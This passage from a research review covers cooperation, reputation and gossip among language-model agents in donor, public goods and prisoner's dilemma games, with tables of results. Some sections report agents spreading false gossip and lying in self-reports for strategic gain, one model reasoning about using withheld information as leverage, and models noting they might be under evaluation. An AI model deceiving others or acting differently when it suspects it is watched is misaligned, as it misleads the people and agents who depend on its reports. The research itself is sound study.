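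The chain of records was meant to make that judgement possible. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened it to only A's last donation, Claude's societies improved less and Gemini's early gains disappeared. The agents may have been using the longer chain to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, or it may simply have given them a better idea of how generous their society was.

The second reading has more support. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes described preliminary tests in which Claude seemed to treat an agent that had refused a taker no better than one that was merely selfish. Claude's late strategy quoted above has the same flaw, since it gives 25 per cent to anyone whose last donation was zero, whatever B had done. This evidence suggests that Claude's agents rewarded generosity and withheld help from the ungenerous but had not learned the rule that protects those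 who enforce the norm.

### Selection or generous rewriting?

Claude's societies could have become more generous in two ways. Generous agents might have earned more and survived, as indirect reciprocity predicts, or newcomers might have written slightly more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents survived.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot separate the two. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, but they describe the effect as quite weak. They also noticed that Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous.

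*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this. In the study, societies of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did arithmetic for pay. The agents differed only in their prompts, and when one went bankrupt, the model rewrote a successful agent's prompt to make a replacement. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a control, the researchers removed agents at random, so success made no difference, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, the second rise could be due to chance, but it is about half the size of the first.

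The equivalent control for the donor game would choose the six survivors at random. If giving among Claude agents still rose, much of what looks like an evolving norm would come from how Claude rewrites advice.

### Who decided that units mattered?

Anagnou and Salge use the donor game as an example of a wider problem with research on norms among language models. For agents to maintain a norm by reward and punishment, each must have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about. In the donor game, the experimenters supplied the stake by explicitly stating the agents' goal in the prompt, and the rules made giving to generous agents a sensible way to pursue it. The results therefore do not show which stakes the models acquired in training, such as a concern for fairness or for pleasing others.

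Experiments on people also set payoffs, and nobody dismisses them for that reason. Anagnou and Salge reply that we know a lot from ordinary life about what people care about, but very little about the equivalent in language models.

A partial defence of the experiment is that all three models had the same goal and payoffs, so these cannot explain why Claude's societies grew rich and GPT-4o's did not. The difference must come from the models' training, but it could be a difference in skill, generosity, or how literally each model takes an instruction to maximise its own units.

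In informal tests by Vallinder, reminding GPT-4o agents that others would cooperate with them in return raised their giving surprisingly little, which suggests that they had not simply overlooked the advantage. Assigning them all a personality chosen to favour cooperation raised it a lot. Neither change made GPT-4o's societies improve across generations the way Claude's did.

A test of what the models care about would need to drop both the stated goal and the removal of low earners, then compare the result with the original game. Dropping only the goal would leave selection, which can also shape behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents what the market paid for, and the agents had no memory or feedback, yet their behaviour still followed the payments. In a second market that charged for every token, the agents began writing less, and their accuracy fell to 10 per cent although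 nobody had rewarded wrong answers.

Anagnou and Salge also propose criteria for deciding whether a group has a norm. Its members' behaviour must converge, the convergence must depend on how they treat one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviour. Claude's societies arguably meet the last criterion, since some became cooperative and others did not under the same rules. Whether they meet the second is still unknown, because Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain of records but did not remove it. If Claude agents kept giving most of their units to recipients they knew nothing about, unconditional generosity would be a better explanation than a norm.

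### Mixed societies and newer models

Agents in the real world will meet agents that run other models, and Vallinder tested one mixed society. It began with four agents of each model, and each later generation added two of each. Its score was only slightly higher than that of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. Vallinder's explanation is that GPT-4o agents did well at first by taking from generous partners, who then became less generous. Vallinder expects that one or two GPT-4o agents in an established Claude society would do badly because the majority would refuse to give to them, but had not tested this.

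Five runs per model is also a small sample when the outcomes vary so much. Vallinder and Hughes added ten more for Claude but none for the other models, even though a Gemini run cost only nine cents.

All three models date from 2024, and the closest tests of newer models use a different game or different rules. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used the donor game but let agents gossip and left out the generations. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the most successful cooperative strategies in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, whereas OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. The same paper cites a larger study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents under cultural evolution, in which newer models made outcomes worse. It is unclear whether population size or the selection method explains the disagreement.

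Affonso measured how often newer models cooperated in repeated games after their partner had cooperated and after it had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT rank in the same order as in the donor game, but GPT-4.1 returned cooperation far more often than its successor, GPT-5 Mini. A model's developer is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will return cooperation. Llama 3.3 cooperated more with partners that had just defected, although it had strongly favoured partners that cooperated when Pal and colleagues asked it isolated questions.

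*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment on how three newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, respond to a partner's reputation. Together, the models cooperated 61.9 per cent of the time with partners that had a good reputation and 41.5 per cent with partners that had a bad one. How the partner played mattered much more: they cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The experiment tested direct reciprocity, whereas a donor in Vallinder and Hughes's game can judge a recipient only by its record.

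## Reputation and gossip: whom agents judge worthy of help

As the donor game showed, observers who see only a record of past gifts cannot tell a donor who refused to help a cheat from one who is merely selfish. For indirect reciprocity to work, observers need a rule that turns what they saw into a reputation. Most theories allow only two reputations, good and bad.

### Four rules for judging a donor

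Under all the common rules, helping a partner with a good reputation earns the donor a good reputation, and refusing earns the donor a bad one. The rules differ when the partner has a bad reputation. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* lists the four rules that researchers study most, and the table shows the donor's new reputation under each.

| Rule | Helped a good partner | Refused a good partner | Helped a bad partner | Refused a bad partner |
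|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring is a two-valued version of the public score in Nowak and Sigmund's model, and only the donor's action matters. Its weakness is that donors get a bad reputation even for refusing to help a cheat. Suppose Ann has to decide whether to help Bob, who never helps anyone. Refusing saves her c, but if the next donor knows her record with probability q, she can expect to lose q × b. She therefore does better to help Bob whenever q > c/b, the same condition that makes people help one another in the first place. If she refuses him anyway, the next donor may refuse her and get a bad reputation in turn, so a single cheat can start a chain of refusals among people who would otherwise all have helped.

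Simple standing removes this problem by excusing donors who refuse to help a bad partner. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* traces the idea to Sugden's "standing" model and notes that standing rules beat scoring rules in most theoretical comparisons. Stern judging is stricter, since a donor who helps a bad partner also gets a bad reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own rule. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging won out, and in a separate comparison image scoring did considerably worse than the other rules. Pacheco and colleagues attribute stern judging's success to its clarity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and anyone can recover a good reputation in a single move.

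The rule for judging reputations matters less if people can choose their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations in which a standing rule produced 85 per cent cooperation among players with assigned partners. When players chose their own partners, standing and image scoring both produced about 96 per cent.

People do not quite follow any of the four rules. In an experiment with three levels of reputation, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* found that helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing usually lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* also found that people judge such refusals neutrally.

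### Extracting a rule from 43,200 answers

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested which rules language models use by giving 21 models 43,200 short stories each. Each story described a named donor helping or refusing to help a named recipient, and told the model whether it had earlier thought the recipient good or bad. The model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Varying the phrasing, the names and the kind of help gave 10,800 stories for each of the four columns in the table above. The share of "good" answers in each column defines the model's rule.

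With a good recipient, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which called 85 per cent of the refusers good. With a bad recipient, the models disagreed widely:

| Model | Approved of helping a bad recipient | Approved of refusing a bad recipient | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100.0% | 3.0% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
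| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 62.1% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 68.5% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern judging |

In most model families, newer and larger models moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging.

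The details of the story also affected the verdict. Changing the gender or apparent home region of the people named shifted average approval by nearly 10 per cent at most. The situation mattered more. Models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the story described a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it mentioned only unspecified help. That seems partly reasonable, because refusing food money to a hungry person is worse than declining a vague request, whatever the person has done before.

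The forced choice makes the comparison with people harder, because a model could not easily rate a justified refusal as neutral, as people do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge anyone on so little information, mostly in stories where the donor had refused to help, and the researchers left those answers out. Its 62.1 per cent therefore covers only the stories it judged.

### What the rules would do to a society

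Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people playing the donor game, with a benefit five times the cost and a 1 per cent chance of each kind of error. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those with a good reputation, and people tended to copy whoever earned more. Their opinions of one another all came from a single language model. The second column below shows how often people helped under each pure rule when everyone shared the same opinions.

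| Rule | Cooperation with shared opinions | Two observers disagree about the recipient. Do they then disagree about the donor? |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | Always |
| Simple standing | 75% | Only if the donor refused |
| Image scoring | 51% | Never |
| Shunning | 24% | Only if the donor helped |

The last column follows from the definitions, and it explains the results when people formed their opinions privately. Suppose one observer thinks Bob is good and another thinks he is bad. Under stern judging, whatever Ann does to Bob, one of them will approve and the other will not, so they will disagree about Ann too. Such disagreements spread until reputations mean little. When opinions were private, Llama 3.3 70B's judgements sustained almost no cooperation, although they had sustained the most when opinions were shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring,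 sustained moderate cooperation in both cases.

Small departures from a rule can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's judgments were fairly close to simple standing, but it approved of a fifth of the donors who had refused to help a good recipient. That was enough to keep cooperation low even with shared opinions.

The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its opinion. In practice, people use different models and often ignore them, which would produce the disagreement that undermines the stricter rules.

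### Instructions that changed the verdicts

The researchers tested whether an extra instruction could change how four models judge donors. In one version, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then approved of helping a bad recipient in 87 per cent of stories, up from 62, and of refusing one in 44 per cent, down from 70. Both changes moved it towards image scoring, which in the simulation sustains only about half the possible cooperation when people share their opinions. Gemini seems to have followed the instruction by approving of help regardless of who receives it, which means donors can't refuse a cheat without risking their own reputation.

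Other instructions had less predictable effects. When asked to imagine being the donor, Phi-4 approved of refusing a bad recipient in 84 per cent of stories, up from 53. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85 per cent of stories to 2. Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed under any of the four instructions.

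### Groups with one bad member

Judging is harder in groups, because a single contribution benefits good and bad members alike. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, searched all 262,144 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy for a three-player public goods game. They found 128 that sustained high cooperation even when contributing was barely worthwhile for the group. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", which means that a player should contribute if both other players are good, but a good player should hold back if exactly one of the others is bad.

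Stopping when just one player is bad matters most because cheats nearly always appear alone while they are still rare. If 2 per cent of a population has a bad reputation, the chance that exactly one of two random partners is bad is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9 per cent. The chance that both are bad is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. A rule that punishes cheats only in pairs therefore hardly punishes them at all.

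Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether contributing or holding back was acceptable in each situation, with 50 queries per case. They labelled the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. Given only the rules of the game, both models largely approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whoever the partners were, which is close to image scoring.

Each of two longer prompts made the models more willing to approve of holding back, especially when both partners were bad. One prompt summarised the features shared by the eight successful rules for pairs, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. But when only one partner was bad, the models approved of holding back in only a minority of answers, so most of the change came when both were bad, which seldom happens.

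Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. That is right by the standard of their theory, but the theory leaves out some reasons for leniency. Holding back also hurts the good third player, and the models were asked whether the action was acceptable, which is partly a moral question. Strict rules are also risky, because under 12 of the 128 combinations, if too many people start with a bad reputation, nearly everyone ends up with one and cooperation never recovers.

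### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

In these studies the models judged other people's generosity but had nothing to give. Zhu and colleagues had agents do both, in a system they call ALIGN. A turn of their donor game has four steps:

1. The program pairs two agents. The donor reads its own past encounters and a public log of messages, then helps or refuses.
2. The recipient sees what the donor did. No other agent does.
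3. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words about the donor.
4. The program adds the message to the log, where every agent can read it from then on.

Gossip costs the writer nothing and takes nothing from the donor directly. It can only affect how later partners treat the donor.

The researchers never paired the same two agents twice, to rule out direct reciprocity. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so each game lasted 36 rounds and each agent was the donor four times, but the prompt described the game as endless because otherwise a self-interested agent would have no reason to help. A donor who helped lost 1 and the recipient gained 5. In a second game, with five agents and ten rounds, both partners chose at the same time and then wrote about each other. The table gives the percentage of choices in which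 agents helped, averaged over five runs. The first four models are chat models, and the researchers class the other four as reasoning models.

| Model | Donor game: no gossip | Donor game: gossip | Two-way game: no gossip | Two-way game: gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 91 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 5 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 0 | 17 |
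| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 0 | 95 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 49 |

With gossip, DeepSeek Reasoner went from never helping to always helping in both games, the largest increase, and o4-mini's increase was nearly as large. GPT-4o Mini's rate of helping rose little in the two-way game because it already helped most of the time without gossip.

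A similar change occurred in a simulated market of six buyers and six sellers when buyers could review sellers. High-quality goods cost more to make, and sellers running DeepSeek Reasoner supplied them 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with reviews.

### Reputation as an investment

Zhu and colleagues also changed how much the agents should value the future. Let d be the value today of one unit received a turn later. An agent that alternates between giving and receiving, in a society where everyone helps, can expect

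−c + d × b − d² × c + … = (d × b − c)/(1 − d²)

An agent that refuses and loses its reputation gets 0. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile when d is above 0.2. At d = 0.1 it is worth about −0.5, and at d = 0.5 it is worth 2. The agents read the value of d in their prompts, and with gossip they helped in the following percentages of turns:

| Model | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
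| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 |

DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini helped only when it benefited them, whereas GPT-4o Mini helped regardless. When the prompt announced that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, none of the four reasoning models helped in more than 2 per cent of turns, even with gossip, but GPT-4o Mini helped in 96 per cent.

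Agents that help out of calculation or unconditional generosity are not following a norm of rewarding those who help others. The prompt included an instruction to pursue their own gain. It also made the calculation easier by including a notice that the recipient would publish a permanent message about what they did.

The main runs also included hints on how to find an equilibrium. Without these hints, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini helped every time in the donor game. The rate of helping fell from 73 to 46 per cent for Kimi-K2 and from 94 to 58 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 60 to 91 per cent for Gemini Flash-Lite. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each model had five runs and the results varied so much.

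The agents needed a shared language. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no explanation of what the digits meant, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98 to 20 per cent. It recovered to 99 per cent when the prompt defined 1 as approval. Words such as "selfish" and "generous" need no definition because the models learned their meaning, and probably some of the social expectations they carry, from human writing.

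### False and strategic gossip

Some models spread false reports without being told to. In one case, an agent running Gemini Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help. An agent running Qwen3 accused a donor of defecting, although the donor had helped it, and advised the others to withhold help.

The game's incentives don't prevent recipients from lying. Zhu and colleagues prove that a recipient cannot gain by lying in their equilibrium, but only because nobody judges recipients by what they write, so a recipient gains nothing by telling the truth either.

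Letting only the recipient report also gives donors a reason to help cheats. In the strategy used for the proof, donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing. If a donor refuses a known cheat, the cheat will truthfully report the refusal, and other donors will then refuse that donor. Image scoring has the same flaw. Written gossip can avoid it if readers check who wrote a complaint and what that agent had done before.

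Some agents apparently checked the gossip they received. In one experiment, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other, and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. In a simpler test, agents also gave less and less to a single agent that always refused to help and never wrote anything.

Agents had more trouble when donors could publish reports about themselves. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini continued to help almost every time and told the truth about it. Three other models helped much less often, and many of their reports were false:

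| Model | Helped, no self-reports | Helped, self-reports allowed | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

In one example, an agent running Qwen3 reasoned that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that future partners might not know whom to believe. Every Qwen3 agent refused to help, so they all earned nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust because most models, five of the eight, still cooperated, but a public market might also include the other three.

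Strategic lies also reduced cooperation in a preliminary experiment in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026). The ten agents, which were not language models, learned by trial and error and passed on numerical scores. Cooperation was 73 per cent when they shared their scores truthfully and 47 per cent when they could manipulate them. The paper suggests that each agent could keep a trust score for every informant and lower it when later observations contradict what the informant said.

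ALIGN's public log at least ensures that all agents read the same messages. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after each encounter whether to gossip about its partner and, if so, chooses one listener. This is closer to how people gossip, but agents may hear different stories about the same partner. Pires and colleagues' simulation suggests that strict judging rules would do badly in such a system.

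### Do models give as they judge?

Llama 3.3 gives the clearest reason to doubt that a model's judgments predict its behavior. It was the only stern judge among the 21 models, meaning that when a recipient was bad, it approved of most refusals to help and disapproved of most help. Yet in Affonso's repeated games, it cooperated more often with partners that had just defected, the opposite of what a stern judge would do.

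GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more forgiving of bad partners as judges than as players. They mostly disapproved of withholding help, even from bad partners, yet in Pal and colleagues' experiment both always defected after a partner had exploited them. The comparison is indirect because the prompts and games differed, and because the players were responding to harm done to themselves while the judges were assessing strangers.

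In Zhu and colleagues' game, the same agents decided whether to help each other and judged each other's choices. In the version with unexplained digits, one agent running o4-mini refused to help because it saw no benefit in a good reputation. The recipient, also running o4-mini, marked the refusal with a 0 to discourage others from refusing. A purely selfish agent has good reason to do both, since helping lowers its own payoff and criticizing doesn't. In ALIGN, harsh gossip may therefore show only that an agent wants others to be generous.

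A direct test would have the same agent rate four donors, one for each column of the table of rules, and later choose whether to help each of them by giving up some of its own resources. In some sessions, nobody else would learn whether the agent helped. If in those sessions it still helps the donors it rated good and refuses the ones it rated bad, its ratings reflect a rule that it follows even when it has nothing to gain.

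## Reasoning models, public goods and the rules that restore cooperation

A player in a public goods game cannot help some members of the group and refuse others, as the agents in the gossip experiments could with their partners.

### One round with four players

Suppose four players start with 100 points each. Each either contributes all 100 to a pool or keeps them, and the experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four. Ann, Bob and Cara contribute, and Dan keeps his points. The pool of 300 doubles to 600, so everyone receives 150. Dan also has the 100 he kept, so he finishes with 250 and the others with 150. If Dan had contributed too, all four would have finished with 200.

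| Other players who contribute | You contribute | You keep your points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player who keeps the points ends up with 50 more than one who contributes them, although each contribution raises the group's total by 100 points. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, note that people's contributions usually start fairly high and decline as the game is repeated. Conditional cooperators help explain the decline, since they give less after seeing someone like Dan, and others then respond to them.

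### Longer reasoning, smaller contributions

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used these payoffs to test whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative. They took the idea from an experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more, a result psychologists still dispute.

GPT-4o first played a single round 100 times under each condition. The prompt gave the rules and set no goal. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of this drop. In one five-step answer, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not asked for. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

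Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies. In each cell below, the ordinary model comes first.

| Models | Dictator game: share given away | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
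| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini went from always contributing to almost never contributing, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without extended reasoning, but it gave away half its points in the dictator game, so general stinginess does not explain its defections.

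All of these were single rounds in which the model knew nothing about its partners, so they measure generosity rather than reciprocity.

### Who pays to punish

Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. In one game, the model learned that player B had taken points from player C, and it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did this in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. In another game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. GPT-4o punished the partner in 13 per cent of trials and o1 in 4 per cent. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less in both games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less when they were the victim but more on behalf of someone else.

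GPT-4o defended a stranger far more often than itself, which seems odd for a reciprocator. It may have judged that taking points, as B had done, was worse than failing to give any, as the partner had done.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied punishment over 15 rounds with seven agents running the same model. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment destroyed three of the target's tokens. The prompt did not suggest a goal. Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

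| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not given | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but its agents used rewards almost exclusively, while people punished more often than they rewarded. o3-mini's contributions rose with each higher reasoning setting, so more reasoning does not always mean less giving. Yet at the high setting, its agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

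### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. After each round, the agents learned how many others had contributed. They did not know how long the game would last.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. These figures appear to be each group's total profit above its starting points, out of a possible 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

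GPT-4o contributed less over time when it played with o1, and o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. Both models seem to have cooperated conditionally, but o1's free-riding had the stronger influence. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at 95 per cent and o1 at 20 per cent, an average of 57.5 per cent, and the group average ended below 50 per cent.

### Why reasoning might reduce giving

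One explanation is that reasoning helps models find the choice that earns them the most points. The payoff table shows that keeping the points always earns a player more, and a model that works through it row by row is likely to notice. If this is right, reasoning models should cooperate readily when cooperating is in their own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports this pattern in a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The three reasoning models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not.

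Reasoning can also make a model retaliate more. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents with longer records of past rounds became less cooperative, and that written reasoning made this worse. In the worst case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 93 percentage points less in a trust game when it had to reason before acting. The paper attributes such drops to agents using the record to justify retaliation, which would make them harsh reciprocators rather than selfish agents.

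Li and Shirado suggest another cause, that training rewards winning. Some reasoning techniques come from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models may play the same way in games where everyone can gain. The best evidence for this comes from a task in which helping takes nothing from the helper, so a selfish agent gains nothing directly by refusing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld information anyway, and examined the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of its thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. All three wrote out their thoughts, so reasoning alone cannot explain the gap, which probably comes from differences in training.

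Models may also be treating the prompt as a test. Li and Shirado told every model it was in a study. A model that took this for a game theory exam might give the textbook answer and defect, while one that took it for a test of character might cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often newer models mentioned being evaluated during a cooperation task. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 per cent of ordinary responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent, and GPT 5.6 Sol in 4 of 400 responses across all settings. These counts may be too low for the closed models, because researchers cannot see their full reasoning. They also do not show whether the suspicion changed the models' choices. Hiding the same choice inside an ordinary work task would be a better test.

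The first explanation fits o1 and Gemini best, but it is incomplete. Reasoning can identify which action earns a model the most points, but the model also needs a reason to pursue those points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably do the same arithmetic, but it kept contributing. If the goal matters this much, telling every model to maximise its own points should eliminate the difference between ordinary and reasoning models.

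### Four dilemmas and four ways out

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave exactly that instruction to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma paid 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 3 and its partner 0.
- In the traveller's dilemma, both players named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, each got that many points. Otherwise, both got the lower number, plus 2 for whoever had named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player gains by going one lower than the other, until both name 2.
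- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest while the other decided whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing paid 10 each. If the second player kept everything, it got 20 and the investor 0. If the first player did not invest, the two got 8 between them.
- The public goods game had three players and a pool that grew by half.

With no added rules, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated in about half its choices, and it cooperated less often in the public goods game.

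The researchers then added four mechanisms, meaning rules that change what a choice leads to without preventing anyone from defecting.

**Repetition** keeps the same players together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Against a partner that plays grim trigger (no cooperation after any defection), always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma earns 2/0.2 = 10 points on average. Always defecting earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 3 + 0.8/0.2 = 7 in total.

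Under **reputation**, agents also repeat the game, but with new partners each round. An agent sees what its partner did in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done before that, which could help it recognise a justified refusal.

**Mediation** lets a player hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. A good plan is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The table shows your payoff in the prisoner's dilemma under this plan.

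| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner delegates too.

**Contracts** attach payments to actions and take effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a defector must pay the other player 2. A lone defector then keeps 3 − 2 = 1, and its partner receives 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. A player therefore earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

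The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted for the proposals they approved of, and they played the game with the proposal that received the most approvals.

### How the mechanisms scored

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times and put the results on a common scale:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

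For example, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma under repetition was 1.77, so the score is (1.77 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.77. Applying the same formula to the average payoffs in each game gives these scores.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
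| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices, but in the trust game it depends only on whether the first player invests. An investment gives the two players 20 points in total whether or not the second one shares. A score of 0.89 is therefore possible even if the second player never returned anything, so this column is poor evidence of reciprocity.

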